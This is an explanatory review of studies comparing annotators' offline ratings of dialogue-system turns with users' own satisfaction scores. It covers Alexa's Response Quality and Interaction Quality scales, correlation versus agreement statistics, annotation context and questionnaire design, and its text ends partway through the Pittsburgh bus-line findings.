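# Annotators' ratings of dialogue turns as a measure of user satisfaction

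## What offline ratings are and why they are compared with user surveys

Companies that run voice assistants, telephone information lines and chatbots want to know whether their users were satisfied. They can ask the users, or they can have someone else read or listen to a log of the conversation afterwards and score how well the system did. This second kind of score is an offline rating, and developers often use it as though the user had given it. Researchers test whether this is justified by collecting both kinds of score for the same conversations and comparing them.

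In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, an Amazon paper about the Alexa assistant, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) present a dialogue they wrote to resemble real ones. A user asks for the latest hits, and the assistant starts shuffling a playlist. The user interrupts, telling it to stop and to cancel an evening appointment. The assistant apologizes and says it doesn't know that one. The user rephrases, asking it to cancel the 7 p.m. event if it is raining. The assistant reports a 60% chance of rain and asks whether to go ahead. The user says yes, and the assistant removes the event from the calendar.

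Suppose that an outsider and the user both score this conversation from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

| What the user asked for | Annotator's score | User's score |
|---|---|---|
| Play the latest hits | 5 | 4 |
| Cancel the evening appointment | 2 | 1 |
| Cancel it if it is raining | 4 | 3 |
| Yes, go ahead | 5 | 4 |
| The conversation as a whole | | 4 |

Each of the first four rows is a turn, which is one user request and the system's response to it. All the turns in one session make up a dialogue, or conversation. An annotator rates a logged dialogue without having taken part in it, while a user rating is the satisfaction score given by the person who did. One short dialogue can therefore have an annotator's score for each turn, the user's score for each turn, and the user's score for the whole dialogue. Here the user gave the whole dialogue a 4, although the same user's turn scores average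 3. Perhaps getting the appointment cancelled mattered more to the user than the problem along the way.

Published studies do not always collect all of these. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), for instance, combines turn scores from annotators with dialogue scores from the users themselves. Readers of such papers have to check who gave each "satisfaction" score and what it rates.

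### Why not simply ask the user?

Asking users to rate a dialogue while it is happening can disrupt it. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) note that callers to a telephone service would have to press a button or speak a score after every exchange. This would lengthen a call that costs money, when most callers only want a piece of information quickly, and some might not call again. Rating can also disturb the conversation in a laboratory. For *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009) had people score a telephone restaurant service after every turn. The system waited for each score before giving its next prompt, so anyone who forgot to rate heard only silence, with no explanation. Engelbrecht and colleagues acknowledged that talking and judging at the same time may have interfered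 with each other.

Less intrusive methods get few responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google, which shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response. The 372 developers in the sample used the buttons on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues thought developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work. The response rate was somewhat higher in a customer service study, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, in which Hong and Potteiger (2026) found that customers had rated 537 of a consumer-goods firm's 8,880 support contacts, or about 6%.

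Those six percent also chose whether to respond. When a language model scored every contact in that firm's logs, the average was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the contacts with a survey. Hong and Potteiger conclude that customers who never answer are less satisfied than those who do. Their employer sells this kind of scoring, and the conclusion holds only if the model scores silent customers as accurately as the others, which nobody can check directly. Still, survey researchers have long worried that people who don't respond may differ from those who do, and a small self-selected sample can't rule that out.

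Logs have none of these drawbacks. Annotators can rate them at any time and in any quantity. Three people can rate the same recording, and they can rate it again if the instructions turn out to be bad. Ultes and colleagues add that raters need only a basic understanding of dialogue systems, so they are easy to find. The "experts" in their data were advanced students of computer science and engineering.

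The annotator lacks the user's point of view. Engelbrecht and colleagues put 25 people through the same five scripted dialogues, with a hidden experimenter playing the system's prompts, so that everybody met the same problems at the same moments. Their scores still differed. In one dialogue they ranged from 3 to 5 after the first turn, so no annotator could have matched all 25. When the system made an error, most people lowered their score, but some raised it and explained afterwards that they liked the help the system then offered. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation about chatbots, that a concise recommendation may please a user who likes direct answers and disappoint one who expected detailed steps.

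Annotators also have their own tastes. In *Evaluating Subjective Feedback for Internet of Things Dialogues*, Gordon, Georgila and colleagues asked 199 online raters to rank short smart-home dialogues they had not taken part in. Some raters enjoyed an assistant that answered "roger that", and about as many disliked it.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, these are problems of reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how far a rating measures what people use it to measure, which here is the user's satisfaction. Three annotators who attend only to whether the assistant understood the words may agree almost perfectly without knowing that the user hated its voice. Their scores would be reliable but not very valid as a measure of satisfaction.

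Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, wanted annotators because users' scores vary with their general attitude to talking machines, their opinion of the synthetic voice and the surroundings of the call. They expected trained raters to disregard these factors and judge only the system's behaviour. This should make the scores steadier, but it also leaves out things that satisfied or annoyed the actual caller.

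### Correlation and agreement

Most comparisons of annotators with users report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they always rise and fall together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls whenever the other rises.

In the Alexa example, the annotator's turn scores are 5, 2, 4 and 5. Their average is 4, and they differ from it by +1, −2, 0 and +1. The user's scores are 4, 1, 3 and 4, which differ from their average of 3 by the same amounts. The correlation is the sum of the products of each pair of differences, divided by the largest value that sum could have reached given how widely each set of scores is spread. Both numbers are 6, so the correlation is 1.

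Yet the annotator and the user never gave a turn the same score, since the user's was always one point lower. Pearson's correlation, the version just described, doesn't reflect this difference because it first subtracts each rater's own average. It also ignores differences in spread, so an annotator who uses the scale from 1 to 5 can correlate perfectly with a user who stays between 2 and 4. Spearman's correlation, which is common in this literature because ratings are ordered categories, applies the same calculation to ranks and also gives 1 here. Ultes and colleagues note in passing that two sets of ratings can have total correlation and never agree.

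Agreement needs its own statistic. A usual choice is Cohen's kappa, which takes the share of items on which two raters give the same score, subtracts the share that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the four turns the observed agreement is 0. Chance agreement is 0.125, since the only score that both raters use is 4, the annotator for a quarter of the turns and the user for half. Kappa is therefore about −0.14, beside a correlation of 1. (Some studies use a weighted kappa, which treats a miss by one point more leniently than a miss by four.)

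Ratings can also be close but correlate poorly. If an assistant does well throughout a conversation, the annotator might rate its four turns 5, 5, 4, 5 and the user might rate them 5, 5, 5, 4. These ratings match on half the turns and never differ by more than a point, but their correlation is −0.33.

Researchers in other fields also often confuse correlation with agreement. *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings*, a study of parents and teachers rating children's vocabulary, lists several earlier papers that offered a correlation as evidence of agreement. Which of the two matters depends on the purpose. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that picking out the highest and lowest items only requires raters to put them in a consistent order, while selecting everything above a fixed score requires them to agree on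 the scores themselves.

Dialogue evaluations commonly use a fixed cutoff score to decide which turns are satisfactory, and researchers choose where to set it. Bodigutla and colleagues count a rating of 3 or more as satisfactory, while Wang and colleagues count only 4 and 5. The annotator gave the turn about the rain a 4, and the user gave it a 3. Under Bodigutla and colleagues' rule, both scores mark the turn as satisfactory. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the annotator's score marks it as satisfactory but the user's does not, even though their ratings are perfectly correlated.

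### From PARADISE to single turns

The wish to stop asking users is older than offline rating of turns. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to predict satisfaction from things a log already contains. Users first carry out set tasks with a system and fill in a survey at the end. For each dialogue the evaluator then computes task success, a kappa between the information that user and system exchanged and the information the task called for, along with costs such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. The model is a weighted sum:

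performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, each cᵢ is a cost, and N puts all the measures on a common scale by converting each to the number of standard deviations from its mean. Fitting a linear regression to the survey scores gives the weights α and wᵢ.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A completed its tasks more often, and system B needed fewer repairs. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78, which put B ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. They argued that an evaluator who has the weights no longer needs to collect satisfaction ratings. They also urged caution about applying a formula to other systems or tasks, and later work supported that caution. The formula accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction in the invented data. Models built on data from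 real users usually account for about 50%, according to Engelbrecht and colleagues, and they tend to include different predictors for different systems.

PARADISE could estimate satisfaction for part of a dialogue, but only by assuming that the same factors influence satisfaction during the dialogue and the final survey score. Schmitt and colleagues wanted a score at any point in a live call, so that the system could change its approach or pass the caller to a human if the call was going badly. Training a model to do this requires a label for every turn, and they thought it virtually impracticable to collect these from real users calling for their own purposes. They instead had annotators score the dialogue up to each turn, and called this measure Interaction Quality. They did not call it user satisfaction, because they held that only the user can determine that, and they left the comparison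 with real users' ratings to a laboratory study. Ultes and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings two years later and recommended expert ratings over user ratings in general.

Response Quality, a measure introduced in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), still relied on annotators, but they judged each turn on its own. Language models have since taken over much of the rating, and papers are not always as careful as they once were about what they call the scores. For example, *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) uses the term "human satisfaction" for a score that a language model assigned and reviewers checked.

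### What a validation has to settle

Before correlating annotators' ratings with users' ratings, researchers should establish that both groups are rating the same thing. An annotator who scores whether the system met the request is measuring success, which can be unrelated to satisfaction. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of task-performing AI agents, a human panel rated conversations for satisfaction. Of the conversations it rated satisfied, 57.5% had failed the task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. The two groups also rate different things if the user judges the dialogue so far while the annotator judges only the latest response. Hong and Potteiger, following a long tradition in psychology, also ask that a measure correlate more strongly with what it is meant to capture than with other things.

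The number of rated turns is a poor guide to how far to trust a figure for the strength of the relation, because one person's scores tend to resemble each other. Engelbrecht and colleagues had 1,027 rated turns, but these came from 25 people.

The kind of agreement needed between annotators and users depends on how the ratings will be used. A developer looking for the worst turns in a log mainly needs annotators to rank turns in roughly the order users would. A developer choosing between two versions of a system needs annotators to be equally generous to both. A company reporting what share of its users are satisfied needs scores on the users' own scale, because an annotator who always rates one point too high will give it the wrong share.

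## Collecting the two sets of ratings

A researcher comparing annotators' ratings with users' has to write the annotators' instructions, decide how much of each conversation the annotators can read, and find users willing to rate the same conversations. All of these choices affect the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Two people can agree about what happened in a dialogue and still score it very differently because they were answering different questions about it.

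### The Response Quality scale

Annotators who use Response Quality (RQ), the scheme that Amazon researchers devised for Alexa, listen to the recording and give each turn a score from 1 to 5. They can consult the whole conversation, but they judge each turn for itself. The researchers described the scale twice in 2019, in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, in August and in the paper by Bodigutla and colleagues in November, and the wording changed in between:

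| Score | August 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (terrible) | The system fails to understand the user's goal | It fails to understand and fulfil the request |
| 2 (bad) | It understands the goal but does nothing to satisfy it | It understands the request but does nothing to satisfy it |
| 3 (OK) | It partly satisfies the goal | It understands the request and partly satisfies it, or explains how the user can get it done |
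| 4 (good) | It mostly satisfies the goal | It satisfies the request, but with more information than the user wanted or after extra turns |
| 5 (excellent) | It completely satisfies the goal | It satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

Under the August wording, a 4 and a 5 differ in how much of the user's goal the system achieved, whereas under the November wording both achieve the whole goal and differ in efficiency. Suppose someone asks for tomorrow's temperature and hears the high, the low and a remark about clouds. This reply was a 5 in August, since it completely satisfies the goal, but became a 4 in November. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a later Alexa protocol that uses almost exactly this reply as its example of a 4.

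The addition to point 3 matters more to anyone who uses the scale to sort turns into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In Kachuee and colleagues' example of a 3, a user asks for a song for the baby, and the assistant names an add-on program that could help and offers to enable it. Both Amazon teams count a 3 as satisfactory, so this user counts as satisfied even though the assistant hasn't played a song yet.

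Both 2019 papers appear to report the same user study, with eight users, 30 goals and 950 turns scored for RQ, so a reader can't tell which wording the annotators followed. The choice of wording may have made little difference to the correlation, but anyone who wants to repeat the study has to pick one.

### The Interaction Quality rules

Schmitt and colleagues designed Interaction Quality (IQ) for recorded calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. An IQ score also runs from 1 to 5, but it measures the quality of the dialogue up to the exchange being rated, and raters follow sixteen rules. Every dialogue starts at 5, and the score normally changes by at most one point from one exchange to the next. Raters may take off two points for sudden frustration or hot anger, and they may go straight to 1 if the dialogue collapses, such as when a caller understandably hangs up. After a long bad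 stretch, they should let the score recover slowly.

Some of the rules concern blame. Raters should work out whether the system caused a caller's anger, and need not lower the score if it did not. If a caller realizes they must rephrase a request and then succeeds, the score may rise by two points in one step, because the caller had caused the trouble. A query that the system rejects as out of scope can still count as a completed task.

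Schmitt and colleagues started ratings at 5 because they assumed that callers begin with a positive attitude and saw no way to predict any other attitude. They wrote the rules because raters in earlier work had agreed poorly. The rules do increase agreement, but partly because they limit how far apart ratings can be. Two raters who both start at 5 and move by at most one point can't be more than one point apart on the next exchange, whatever they think of it.

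To see how the two schemes diverge, suppose that a user wants cinema tickets for this evening:

| What happened | RQ | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks when the film is on, and the system lists the times | 5 | 5 |
| The user asks for two tickets at eight, and the system offers a different film | 1 | 4 |
| The user repeats the request, and the system offers the wrong film again | 1 | 3 |
| The user gives the full title, and the system finds the film and asks whether to book | 4 | 3 |
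| The user says yes, and the system books the tickets | 5 | 4 |

The RQ scores drop at the failure and return as soon as the system gets something right. The IQ scores decline by a point at a time and then lag behind the recovery. With a cutoff of 3, RQ marks the two failed turns as unsatisfactory and IQ marks none. The lowest IQ score also falls on a successful turn as well as a failed one, which is why the Amazon researchers thought IQ unsuitable for locating defects. (Other IQ scores are possible. A rater who blamed the user for not giving the full title at once could have put the fourth turn back at 5.)

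These two columns have a correlation of only 0.47, although the same person could have written both. If users score each response while annotators score the dialogue so far, or vice versa, that difference alone will make the correlation low, however well the annotators understand users.

IQ is also harder to apply to assistants that do many things. When a caller starts an unrelated query, raters should disregard the earlier history but give the first exchange of the new query the last score of the old one. This is harmless on the bus line, where an exchange is the system's prompt followed by the caller's reply, because the system has not yet done anything with the new query. An Alexa turn is the user's request followed by the system's response, so the system has already acted on the new query by the end of the first turn. In the dialogue about the hits and the evening appointment, a literal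 reading of the rule would give the failed calendar request a 5, carried over from the music. Bodigutla and colleagues had their IQ annotators mark where each new interaction began, and the annotators often disagreed about that too.

Both schemes use three annotators per turn and combine their scores. The Amazon researchers took the average. Schmitt and colleagues could not use a majority vote, because in 21% of exchanges all three annotators had chosen different scores. They took the median, which matched the individual annotators' scores more often than the rounded average did.

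### What annotators may see

RQ annotators can see what the user said next, which the system could not when it responded. The Amazon researchers told them to use this information, for example when the user complains or rephrases the request.

Reading the turns that follow can reverse an annotator's judgement of a turn. In one of Kachuee and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to call Chris, and the assistant says it is calling Chris. An annotator who stopped reading there would have no reason to object. But the user then says "stop", asks for Christina, and talks for two minutes. The assistant had misheard the name, so the first turn counts as dissatisfying.

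Users don't always show what they think, however. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a customer who wrote civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the conversation 1. Some turns also have no next utterance, such as the last turn of a session or a response that a developer generated offline by running a new version of the system on old requests. Annotators must rate these turns without seeing a user's reaction. If a validation study let annotators read users' reactions, its correlation doesn't apply to such ratings and is probably too high for them, because a reply like "no, that's wrong" tells annotators much about how the user would rate the turn.

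Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested how much the next utterance changes annotators' scores. They took 100 turns from a collection of chats about films, in which one person asks for a recommendation and another plays the part of the system. They then hired 84 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Some of these workers saw only the request and the response, while others also saw the user's reply. Three workers rated each turn on each of four qualities, using a slider from 0 to 100. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user would be, and Siro and colleagues correlated the workers' scores with theirs:

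| Quality | Median, reply hidden | Median, reply shown | Correlation with experts, hidden | Correlation with experts, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Usefulness ratings changed most in the hoped-for direction when workers could see the user's reply. Workers who could not see it rated usefulness almost the same as relevance, probably because they had nothing else to go on. Workers who could see it learned that the user had already watched the film or disliked something about it, and gave lower scores. The correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.66, which is encouraging but not decisive on 100 turns. The experts were not the users either, and if they also read the replies, some of the increase comes from both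 groups having the same evidence.

The user's reply also influenced answers it should not have affected. Some workers called an irrelevant recommendation relevant because the user had accepted it, and the correlation for relevance fell slightly. Others ignored the user and looked up reviews. One of them called a film useful because many people seemed to like it.

Siro and colleagues also argue that seeing the reply helps workers agree when a request is vague or complicated. They split the turns at the median into high- and low-disagreement groups, and between 18 and 25 of the roughly 50 high-disagreement turns moved to the low group once workers saw the reply. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if they took a new median for each condition, half of the turns would fall in the low group by definition, and chance alone would move about 25 of the 50. Their individual examples are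 more persuasive. For instance, some workers had never heard of a film and relied on what the user said about it.

How much of the earlier conversation annotators should read is a separate question. For this, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, used responses from 40 dialogues in the same collection and 78 workers, again with three ratings for each response. Workers judged relevance as yes or no and usefulness on three levels. They always saw the user's next utterance when judging usefulness, and never when judging relevance. Siro and colleagues varied what else they saw, and measured how well the workers agreed with each other by Cohen's kappa:

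| What workers saw besides the current turn | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request for a film | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

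Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation gave the most favourable ratings. They could not know, for example, that the user had already ruled out horror films, so they gave the system the benefit of the doubt. Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more context, but they agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full conversation, because it sometimes contradicted the user's reply. For instance, the system might suggest a film the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might then say they would watch it.

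Only about 15% of usefulness labels were the same when annotators saw none of the earlier conversation as when they saw all of it. Random labels spread evenly over three levels would match about a third of the time, so the context seems to have shifted the scores in a consistent direction as well as adding noise. Studies that show annotators different amounts of the conversation can't be compared as though they used the same measure.

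The first request did remarkably well, considering that Siro and colleagues found it just by searching for phrases such as "looking for". But people in these chats tend to keep one preference throughout, and users of voice assistants rarely do. In the Alexa dialogue, the first request was for music, which would not have helped an annotator with the calendar request. Siro and colleagues also acknowledge that workers who saw the first request may have agreed on labels that were not the best ones. They had no ratings from the actual users, so they could not say how much context brings annotators' ratings closest to the users' own.

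For a validation, it is safest to show annotators everything that came before the turn. Whether to show what came after depends on how the ratings will be used. If annotators will later score both old logs and new responses that users haven't replied to, the researcher should have them rate a sample of turns with and without the later turns visible, and report a correlation for each condition.

### When users rate

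The main choice in collecting users' ratings is whether to ask for a score after each turn or a score at the end. Only scores for each turn can be paired directly with annotators' turn scores, but asking for them interrupts the conversation.

Bodigutla and colleagues had eight users pursue 30 goals. At each turn, the users scored the response for 15 of the goals and the interaction so far for the other 15. Three annotators then rated the turns from the first 15 goals for RQ, and three others rated the turns from the rest for IQ. Having a user question to match each scheme is a strength of the design. But the goals and annotators also differed between the schemes, so a gap between the two correlations may not be due entirely to the schemes.

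The users seem to have found the running score difficult. Bodigutla and colleagues left out turns where users were unsure of their score, so the study has 700 turns for IQ and 950 for RQ. If anything, this should have favoured IQ, since users felt confident about the remaining scores. The difficulty also suggests that people don't naturally keep a running total of their satisfaction, and that a researcher who asks for one may be creating part of what they measure.

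Ultes and colleagues mention special equipment that can reduce the interruption by letting callers enter ratings more easily, but it is expensive and practically confined to the laboratory. Their own data came from a laboratory, where 38 people made 128 calls to the Pittsburgh bus system and rated them as they went. Experts later rated the same 2,897 exchanges.

Asking for a single score at the end avoids interrupting the conversation, but researchers can't divide that score among the turns afterwards. Schmitt and colleagues describe two attempts to infer turn scores from overall ratings, both of which did little better than chance. According to the psychological research that Potteiger reviews, people who look back on an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, so the final score isn't a plain average either. Researchers who need turn-level validation therefore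 have to accept some interruption, but they can add a final score with almost no extra effort.

### Assigned goals and real needs

Schmitt and colleagues saw a dilemma in collecting these ratings. Researchers can bring real users into a laboratory and give them made-up tasks, or they can have experts rate real calls as if they were the callers. Neither method collects satisfaction ratings at each step from people who actually needed a bus.

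When researchers assign the goals, they know what each user was trying to do, can give several people the same goal, and can include functions that few customers use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, recommends this approach for chatbots. Its *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022) describes experiments in which participants come to a laboratory and carry out a realistic task set in advance.

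Laboratory participants don't bear the consequences when the system fails. A participant asked to remove an appointment from a calendar loses nothing if it stays there, and may rate the failure 3 where someone with a real appointment would have rated it 1. Participants with a task sheet also know when they have met the goal, whereas customers may still be working out what they want during the dialogue. Annotators of laboratory dialogues should not see the task sheet unless annotators of real logs will have something similar. Seeing it would otherwise make their task easier than annotating real logs.

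Assigned goals can also distort the sample of turns. Bodigutla and colleagues set no limit on how many turns a user could take, so sessions with the same goal varied in length. A user who persists with a failing request contributes many turns, most of them bad.

Participants also differ from customers in experience. For their study of whole dialogues, Bodigutla and colleagues recruited five experienced users and five novices, who had hardly used the assistant and had never tried the functions being studied. The ten users pursued 40 goals and gave 1,042 ratings, 45% of them from the novices. The researchers wanted both groups because earlier models of satisfaction had not generalized from one population to another.

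Older research gives some reason to think that users' ratings depend partly on their experience and age. In *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, Hone and Graham (2000) review three studies. In one, people thought better of an office speech system after using it. In another, experience affected how acceptable people found a system, and in the third, older participants consistently gave higher ratings than younger ones. An annotator who reads two identical logs will give them the same score, even if one comes from a novice and the other from someone who has used the assistant for years. If the two users' own scores differ, the correlation between annotators' and users' ratings over the whole sample will fall. A researcher who has recorded each user's experience can at least check for this.

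### Who answers

Participants who have agreed to rate every conversation miss few, but customers leave almost all of theirs unrated. In Potteiger's data, from an online fundraising platform's support service, customers rated 3,911 of 70,450 conversations, or 5.55%. Only 2.2% of the conversations had a written remark with the rating.

Most of the ratings received were favourable. Customers gave a 5 to 2,755 conversations, about 70% of those rated. Only 355 received a 3 or less, which is about one in every 200 conversations in the logs. At that rate, a company with 10,000 support conversations could expect about 50 low ratings, very few for testing whether annotators can recognize a dissatisfied customer.

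Paying customers to respond, or interrupting them with the question, would produce more ratings but might also change who answers and how. To check whether the customers who answered are typical, the researcher can have annotators score a random sample of the unrated conversations alongside the rated ones. If the unrated ones score much lower, the customers who answered are probably not typical. Because this check relies on the same annotators whose validity is in question, it can suggest a bias but can't rule one out. A small laboratory study with complete ratings and a larger set of customer surveys have different weaknesses, so a correlation that appears in both is more convincing than one that appears in either alone.

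### Single scores and questionnaires

A score from 1 to 5 takes a second to give, but it doesn't show what the user was satisfied with. Hone and Graham objected to such ratings in their work on SASSI, a questionnaire for speech systems. They cite a study of an automated operator service in which about 60% of users rated one version excellent and 30% another, so the designers could tell which version people preferred but not why.

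Hone and Graham were just as critical of ad hoc questionnaires. Many studies had added up the answers to a list of questions without checking that the questions measured the same thing. Kamm, Litman and Walker, who had also worked on PARADISE, used the sum of a ten-question survey as a satisfaction score. Its questions ranged from whether the system was sluggish to whether the user would use it regularly. Hone and Graham compared summing such answers to adding chalk to cheese. Such totals could also fail to reflect differences between systems. In one large experiment, users' overall ratings did not differ between versions of an interface with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy. In *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, Larsen (2003) similarly concluded that across the field, including in PARADISE, most subjective measures were ad hoc and few researchers had validated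 them.

To build SASSI, Hone and Graham wrote 50 statements about a system, such as that it is easy to use, and asked users of four speech applications how much they agreed with each. They then ran a factor analysis on the 214 completed questionnaires to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fall together, which suggests that the statements in a group measure one underlying attitude. The analysis produced six factors: accuracy of the system's responses, likeability, cognitive demand, annoyance, speed, and "habitability", which is roughly whether users know what they can say and what the system is doing.

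Brunel University's *A Tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)* presents a 34-item questionnaire. Hone and Graham regarded it as a first step that still needed validation. Fourteen years later, in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, Hone (2014) called for a joint effort to turn it into a fully validated tool that people could score. Researchers are still adapting such questionnaires. In *Developing the SUISQ-RVI for streamlined usability assessment of modern speech interfaces*, Li, Tang and colleagues adapted another speech questionnaire because its original structure might not suit AI voice chatbots.

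ITU had meanwhile published its own guidance, *Subjective quality evaluation of telephone services based on spoken dialogue systems* (2003), usually known as P.851 and still listed as in force. It covers how to run the experiments and offers questionnaires on several dimensions of quality. As *Evaluation of Spoken Dialogue Systems* explains, experts examine the interaction logs, and participants answer questions afterwards. This resembles a validation study, except that the experts describe what happened from the developer's point of view and don't estimate the participants' satisfaction. The 2022 chatbot recommendation, P.852, divides ITU's questions into those about the user's background, the individual interaction and the overall impression of the system.

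None of these questionnaires can replace turn scores. Answering 34 items after every turn would require 170 answers for the five-turn cinema dialogue. Users can instead give one score per turn and complete a questionnaire at the end of the session or the study. The questionnaire can then help explain a weak correlation between annotators' and users' scores. If annotators' scores follow users' views of accuracy but not of likeability or annoyance, the annotators are probably judging success and missing other aspects of satisfaction.

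### A checklist for pairing the ratings

- Have both groups rate the same turns, divided in the same way. An exchange under the IQ rules starts with the system's prompt and an Alexa turn starts with the user's request, so carelessly merged scores can end up beside the wrong response. Leave out turns whose score the rules dictate. Each of the 128 calls in Ultes and colleagues' data starts at 5, so those first scores say nothing about whether callers and experts agree. Record every other turn that drops out, and why.

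- Ask both groups the same question. Bodigutla and colleagues asked users how satisfied they were with each response, while RQ annotators scored whether the system had understood and fulfilled the request. It is legitimate to test whether one can stand in for the other, but a low correlation could then come from the questions or from the raters.

- Give both groups the same scale, with the same labels. In Bodigutla and colleagues' scale for whole dialogues, a 3 means moderately satisfied or slightly dissatisfied, and they count it as satisfactory. Users and annotators who read that label differently will disagree exactly where the cutoff falls.

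- Keep annotators from learning the users' scores. This takes some care with audio, because a user who spoke a rating or pressed a key for it has left it in the recording. Someone has to cut it out before the annotators listen, along with any survey comments attached to the log.

- Keep an identifier for every user, session, goal and annotator, and keep the individual scores behind each average. The 950 turns that Bodigutla and colleagues used for RQ came from eight people, nearly 120 turns each on average. Without identifiers, nobody can later tell whether a correlation holds for all eight or mainly reflects two or three of them.

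## What studies comparing annotators with users have found

Only a few published studies have had annotators and users rate the same conversations, and their results range from a correlation of 0.76 to no relation. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) note that many researchers now use outsiders' ratings of old transcripts to measure the user's experience, and call the assumption behind this practice largely untested.

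### Rating Alexa's responses

The figure of 0.76 comes from the Alexa study by Bodigutla and colleagues, in which eight users scored each response for half of their goals and the interaction so far for the other half, to match the annotators' RQ and IQ scores. The two 2019 papers give these results:

| Correlation | RQ (950 turns) | IQ (700 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other, August | 0.94 | 0.26 |
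| Annotators with each other, November | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Annotators with users, August | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Annotators with users, November | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The IQ figures fell between August and November without explanation. Both papers appear to describe the same user study, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations of the 0.76 correlation. The type of correlation is also unclear. The team used Spearman's to compare annotators with each other, but the conclusion of *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* gives "r = 0.76", and r stands for Pearson's elsewhere in that paper.

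Bodigutla and colleagues took the gap between RQ and IQ as a sign that IQ does not carry over well to conversations about many topics. They may be right, but the goals, the annotators and the question put to users also differed between the two halves of the study. The researchers also dropped turns on which users were unsure, but only from the IQ half, so the 0.32 leaves out the turns users found hardest to judge. A cleaner test would have had both groups of annotators rate all the turns.

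Poor agreement among the IQ annotators is probably the main cause of the low figure. If three people's scores hardly rise and fall together, their average can't closely follow a fourth person's scores. Part of the problem was that the IQ rules require annotators to identify where a new task begins, and they agreed little on this (Cohen's kappa was 0.16). In the dialogue about the hits and the evening appointment, for example, one annotator could treat the request to cancel the event if it is raining as another attempt at the same task and keep the score low, while another could treat it as a new question about the weather. The 0.32 is therefore better evidence that annotators couldn't apply IQ consistently to Alexa dialogues than that a running score is a poor guide to satisfaction.

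The 0.76 correlation for RQ comes from requests that were fairly easy to judge. The goals covered eight of Alexa's domains (subject areas), six of which treat each request as independent of earlier ones. When someone asks for a song or a temperature, a listener can usually tell whether the assistant delivered it. The other two domains required the assistant to carry information from one turn to the next, and Bodigutla and colleagues gave no separate correlation for them.

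The annotators also seem to have been experienced. When three novices rated 400 turns, agreement among them was 0.75 instead of 0.94. Bodigutla and colleagues did not report how well the novices' scores matched users' scores, so a company that hires new annotators can't count on their scores matching users' scores at 0.76.

The studies also did not report whether annotators rated turns more generously than users did. If annotators were more generous, a fixed cutoff would miss some of the turns that users found unsatisfactory.

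Both 2019 papers also report a correlation of about 0.79, but it is between annotators' satisfaction ratings and a statistical model's predictions, so it doesn't confirm the 0.76 between annotators and users. The 2020 follow-up, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, repeats that RQ ratings correlate highly with users' turn ratings, citing the 2019 study. The team could not test this again on its own 3,129 dialogues, because annotators rated the turns and users rated only whole dialogues.

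### Calls to the Pittsburgh bus line

The comparison on Let's Go, Pittsburgh's phone line for bus information, had more users. For the 2,897 exchanges that both the 38 callers and the experts rated, Ultes and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5 between the two sets of ratings. In their weighting, a one-point disagreement counts a quarter as much as a four-point one.

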